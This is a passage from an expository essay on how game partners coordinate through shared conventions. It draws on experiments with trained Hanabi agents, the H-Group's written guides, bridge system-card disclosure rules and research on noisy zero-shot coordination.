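To measure how much conventions contribute to the score, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from using them. Whenever an agent was about to make a certain kind of play, they blocked that play and the agent took its next-best move. Blocking any common move disrupts a game, so for comparison they also blocked plays at random, equally often. Every version used the same 1,000 shuffled decks.

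Blocking a single kind of play lowered the score only slightly. The kind that contributed most to the gap made up about an eighth of all plays, and blocking it lowered the average score by 0.39 points. Blocking random plays lowered it by 0.27, so the convention itself was worth at most about 0.12 points, a difference that chance could explain.

Blocking the eight kinds that contributed most, one at a time, lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84 points. With only one kind blocked, the agents could still act on the same meaning in another way.

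When the researchers blocked every immediate response to a colour hint, the agents often held the card and played it later. The share of plays that used a card hinted on an earlier turn rose from 34 to 66 percent, and the score fell by about two points. When the researchers instead banned playing any card that hints had identified only by colour, waiting no longer helped, and the score fell by 5.77 points. The researchers did not retrain the agents under these restrictions, and doing so might have recovered some of the lost points.

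### What a few stated rules could achieve

The experiment did not include a briefing, so any conclusions about one are inferred. The eight kinds of play were worth 1.84 points together, or 0.23 each on average, but removing one while keeping the other seven lowered the score by only about 0.1 points. The first conventions a pair adopts should therefore be worth more than the last, and a briefing that names two or three well-chosen rules might provide much of the benefit.

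This reasoning assumes that the partners understand each other on everything else, as two copies of one agent do. Strangers might follow conflicting conventions on any point their briefing left out. Fukushima and Puphal also paired agents from different levels, and the mismatch hurt their play. When a level-5 agent played a card straight after a colour hint from a level-1 partner, the play failed 13.3 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when its partner was a copy. The pair averaged 19.33 points, fewer than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents score together.

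A short briefing might therefore need one more sentence, such as "take every other hint literally". This would be a safe fallback, like the wall in Cat and Dog. A person or a language-model agent could try to follow it, but a trained level-5 agent couldn't because it has no way to switch off the conventions it has learned.

### A one-hour briefing

Expert players have written down far more than two or three rules. According to H-Group's *About*, the group began in February 2016 with conventions that its members agreed on at the start of a game, and documented them as the list grew. In *The Beginner's Guide*, the H-Group asks newcomers to spend 60 minutes on eight basic strategies. It answers "yes and no" to whether this briefing is "really necessary", explaining that playing with the group without knowing the basic hints would be like people searching for each other in a dark room.

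H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* runs to roughly 3,000 words and still leaves out details, exceptions and rarely used conventions. Reading it aloud would take about 20 minutes, whereas the surgical and anaesthetic briefings described earlier took between 30 seconds and about two and a half minutes.

In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the system, which then had 25 levels. Chen's earlier groups had rarely achieved a perfect score, but Chen found that a team using only the level-2 conventions can get one more often than not if it makes few mistakes. An experienced player replied that the best players, using the most advanced conventions, get one in about 80 to 83 percent of games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that the first conventions help the most.

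Adding more rules can do harm. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* tells new players not to rush through the reference pages, because mistakes and miscommunication often outweigh the gains from advanced techniques. It also calls the rules defaults that players can modify with judgment and experience. Chen writes that expert teams have to predict one another's judgments several turns ahead, so the group went through every move after each game. These debriefs deal with what the written rules leave open.

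Players who have studied the same guide can settle a great deal by naming it. Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs who appeared together only once in their data and had hardly played anyone else in it. The gap for these near-strangers was 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs who had played at least five games together, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the near-strangers may have met in games outside the data. Still, the H-Group's conventions seem to help near-strangers coordinate, as an airline's standing procedures do for its crews.

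A language model could read the guide in seconds, but DeepSeek-R1 still lost at least half of its two-player games after reading a description of these conventions. Programmers can also build the rules in by hand. The documentation for *Raikan*, a program that plays by H-Group rules, describes its level as "Experienced beginner maybe?"

### Disclosure in bridge

Bridge partnerships have to write their conventions down. Four people play in two pairs and bid in turn before the card play begins. Partners use the bids to describe their hands, in codes agreed on beforehand. The opponents are entitled to know what the bids mean, so organisers require pairs to disclose their systems.

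The World Bridge Federation requires a two-page system card, along with any supplementary sheets, at its championships. Its *Guide to Completion of the System Card* is at least 14 pages long. At junior events, its *Systems regulations* require players to register their cards in advance so that other teams can obtain them. At one championship, a pair that missed the deadline could be required to play a standard system for the first two days. The standard system is another case of a shared document replacing a private agreement.

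Players need a lot of background to understand even a full card. In its *system cards*, the English Bridge Union warns that a summary of a system "is not a place to learn how to play."

Bridge rules also cover conventions that partners develop without discussing them. The European Bridge League's *Psychic Bidding Guidelines* require a pair to disclose when they can anticipate that a partner will sometimes grossly misdescribe a hand, even if they learned this only by playing together. Experienced partners can evidently describe some of their unspoken habits, but only the ones they have noticed.

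### When partners have different versions of the task

Two people can agree on the same words and still act differently. MIT ESP's *Hanabi II* (2023), a class handout, borrows ideas from the H-Group but warns that its conventions are not fully compatible with the H-Group's. In its version of the finesse, a player plays the rightmost unhinted card. A player from that class and one from the H-Group could agree to "play finesses" and then choose cards at opposite ends of the hand. Even "leftmost" refers to different cards if one player adds new cards on the left and the other on the right.

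Partners can also disagree about the task itself. Research on zero-shot coordination usually assumes that both partners know exactly what game they are playing and that each knows the other knows it too. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and offers the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers, whose sensors give slightly different information about the same disaster zone.

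One test game has three levers with different values. Two players earn the value of a lever if they both pull it and lose 2 points if they pull different ones, but each sees only an inaccurate reading of the values. Suppose the levers are worth 6, 5 and 3. Alice's readings are 5.5, 6.2 and 2.8, and Bob's are 6.4, 4.9 and 3.5. If they have agreed to pull the most valuable lever, Alice pulls the second and Bob pulls the first, so they lose 2 points even though both understood and followed the agreement.

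The rule "pull the first lever" would avoid this mistake, as long as they both number the levers in the same order. But if they agreed on it before seeing the readings, they would give up the chance to choose a better lever. If they could talk after seeing the readings, they could average them to get 5.95, 5.55 and 3.15, and both choose the first lever.

Anwar and colleagues' agents could not talk, but in a 16-round version of the game each could see the other's last move. When one partner had better readings than the other, agents trained with one fixed level of accuracy scored only about as well as if both had the worse readings. Agents trained with a range of accuracies did much better. When one saw the true values and the other's readings were very inaccurate, they performed about as well as two fully informed agents, presumably because the poorly informed partner followed the other's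 lead.

These agents had at least approximate information about how accurate each partner's readings were, which strangers could share in one sentence of a briefing. The information would help only if both partners could use it. When Anwar and colleagues paired an agent trained across a range of accuracies with one trained at a single level, the pair did little better than two agents trained at a single level.

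The same problem could arise in Hanabi, because some experiments let a team keep its points after it loses its last life. Two players might agree to take more risks near the end of the game. If only one of them thinks the team will keep its points, that player may gamble the last life on a card the other would not play.
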